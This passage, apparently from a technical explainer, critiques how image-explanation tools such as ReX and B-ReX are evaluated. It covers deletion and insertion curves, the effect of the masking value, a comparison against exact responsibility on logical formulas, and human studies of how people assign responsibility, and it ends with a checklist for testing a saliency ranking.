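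A direct test of the argument would use MultEX to count the explanations in each picture, then compare deletion scores on the pictures with only one. If ReX still scored much higher than GradientSHAP on those pictures, multiple explanations could not be the reason for the gap.

### How the masking value affects the curves

The curves also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced pixels with noise, with a single value such as zero or the mean, with nearby parts of the picture, or with versions of the picture that keep only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

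The same thing happens in a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting the first to zero changes the score by 0.3 and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9, so the second matters more. If we instead add noise that averages 0.5 to each pixel, the average changes are 1.5 and 0.5, and the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for such models, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are among the optimal methods when pixels are replaced with zero, while plain gradients are optimal with uniform noise.

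Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of its score comes from pictures far from anything in the model's training data, whereas 80 per cent of the deletion score comes from fairly normal pictures. They think insertion looks stable because it mainly rewards a method for quickly getting the model past these unnatural pictures.

ReX's insertion scores are less impressive because ReX ranks pixels by testing mutants that are mostly blank, and the early part of an insertion curve uses the same kind of image. If a model behaves oddly on nearly blank images, ReX could produce a misleading map that still gets a high insertion score.

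Picard and colleagues found that none of the replacements they tested both removed information well and kept the images natural. They propose generating a replacement for each model by searching for an image whose features in the model's next-to-last layer are zero. This improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method that can score higher than leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. A good score on one curve is therefore weak evidence by itself. It helps to compare it with the score of a random ranking on the same pictures, a baseline that KernelSHAP happens to provide here.

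### Comparing tools with exact responsibility

Small inputs allow a stricter check, because we can compute the correct scores. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues did this for logical formulas with three to ten variables. They generated ten random formulas of each size in two families. The first family used only "and" and "or", while the second, called non-monotonic, also used "not" and "exclusive or". Each input had twelve variables, some of which had no effect, and the researchers ran the tools on every combination of values. They also trained a small network on each formula until it made no errors.

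Their own tool, B-ReX, applies ReX's repeated cutting to groups of variables and masks them with a third value, "Unassigned". ReX cuts at random, but B-ReX uses the responsibility scores found so far to form groups with roughly equal total responsibility, so unimportant variables stay together and important ones are examined more closely.

To compare each tool with exact responsibility, the study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This treats each set of scores as shares of a total. If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, the divergence is

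½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

It is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. These are the averages for formulas with ten variables:

| Method | "And" and "or" only | Non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
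| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

DeepLift is another method that passes the output back through the network. B-ReX had the lowest divergence for every size of formula in both families. On non-monotonic formulas, its lead over integrated gradients narrowed as the number of variables grew. B-ReX's divergence was 0.021 with three variables and 0.072 with ten, compared with 0.071 and 0.105 for integrated gradients. Images have thousands of times as many parts as these formulas have variables, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate ReX is on images.

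B-ReX did worse than some other tools in a separate test on the formula "(x₁ xor x₂) and (x₃ xor x₄)", where "xor" means "exclusive or". The test measured how often a tool's top-ranked variables were exactly the relevant ones. Gradient saliency succeeded for 77 per cent of inputs, DeepLift for 73 per cent and B-ReX for 64 per cent.

This test uses Tritscher and colleagues' definition of "relevant", which counts only decisive variables and so differs slightly from responsibility. But that difference doesn't explain all of B-ReX's errors. If relevance passes down from one gate to the next, the two definitions select the same variables unless both halves of the formula are false, which happens for a quarter of the inputs. Exact responsibility would then succeed for at least 75 per cent of inputs, so some of B-ReX's errors must come from approximation.

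It is unclear whether all the tools explained the same model. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues write that they trained the networks to test gradient-based methods. They also write that each explainer ran on a model for each formula, but don't say whether that model was the network or the formula itself. B-ReX needs a model that accepts "Unassigned", which a formula in three-valued logic does but an ordinary network trained on True and False may not. If B-ReX used the formula and the gradient methods used the network, some of the difference between their results could come from the network's behaviour between valid inputs. Running B-ReX on the trained networks, with False or a random value as the mask, would settle this.

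Even a fair version of the experiment would test only how well each tool approximates responsibility, not whether responsibility is the right target. A tool that computed Shapley values exactly would still score badly if those values differ from responsibility. In the toy picture, the shares for A, B and C are 1/3 each under ordinary responsibility, and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 under Shapley values. The divergence between them, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.08. Even exact sufficient responsibility, which the 2026 paper defines as ReX's target, has a divergence of 0.02 from ordinary responsibility.

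Exact comparison also becomes harder outside two-layer models. In a benchmark from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, exhaustive search for actual causes reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables.

Hana Chockler and David Kelly, who helped to develop ReX, co-wrote the image benchmark, the formula study and the earlier comparison on brain scans. Developers know how to get the best from their own tool, and they choose the measures. The results may still be right, and many in the published tables go against ReX. Picard and colleagues are a separate group, but they examined the curves, not ReX. A comparison by another group, with settings tuned for every tool, would therefore be more valuable than another collection of images.

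### How people share out responsibility

One argument for using responsibility as a target is that people judge responsibility in a similar way. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested this with a game in which each of 69 participants played ten rounds with three computer players. In each round, everyone had to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, which the participant saw for 12 seconds. The participant then learned whether the team had won and rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

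The rule for winning differed between three groups of participants. In the first, the team lost if its errors added up to more than 6. In the second, it lost if the worst player's error was more than 2. In the third, it won only if at least one player was exactly right.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. The matching model rates players by the size of their errors. The counterfactual model is the but-for test, which gives full responsibility to anyone who could have changed the result alone. The structural model is Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1). Suppose John, Toby, Mark and Kathy make errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1 under the worst-player rule. John's error or Toby's would have been enough to lose the round, so neither could have changed the result alone, and the but-for test gives everyone 0. The structural model gives John and Toby 5 out of 10 and the others 0.

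The structural model fitted best, with a median correlation of 0.61 between its predictions and a participant's ratings, compared with 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. The structural model fitted best for 52 participants, and the matching model for the other 17. This is good evidence that people assign responsibility to redundant causes, even though those causes fail the but-for test. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in ratings. Participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size of the error did not affect the result, and the researchers suggest that a weighted version of the model might fit better.

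*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) later reported three experiments in which blame also depended on the number of ways a person could have become decisive. The responsibility measure does not depend on that number, which is why A and C tie in the toy picture. People who judge as these participants did would probably give C more responsibility than A.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* reports that ratings also depend on how important a player seemed before anyone acted. When the experimenters held that constant, ratings rose as fewer changes were needed to make the player decisive, as the structural model predicts. The average rating was 48 when two changes were needed and about 58 when one was. The model's responsibility scores for these cases are 1/3 and 1/2, so the order was right, but the ratings rose less steeply than the scores.

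These studies are some evidence that readers will find a responsibility ranking natural. But they are about how people judge other people, so they can't show whether a network used the pixels ranked highest in a map.

### A checklist for a ranking

1. Run the model on the extracted pixels alone. Reject the explanation if they don't give the label, or if a picture filled with the masking value gives it too. If the confidence is very low, set a minimum and extract again.
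2. Repeat the ranking with other random seeds and at least one other masking value. Don't rely on regions that appear only once.
3. Compare the ranking with a random order and with a map that always highlights the centre. Reject it if it needs as many pixels as they do to produce the label.
4. Compare the map with the exact responsibility of a few large blocks.
5. Mask the extracted pixels in the full picture. If the label stays, keep the explanation but look for others.
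6. If you can change the network's weights, randomise them and make a new map. Some methods give similar maps for trained and random networks, as *Sparks of Explainability* recounts, and such a map can't show what the network has learned.
7. Use a human outline to question the model, not to reject a map that passes the other checks.
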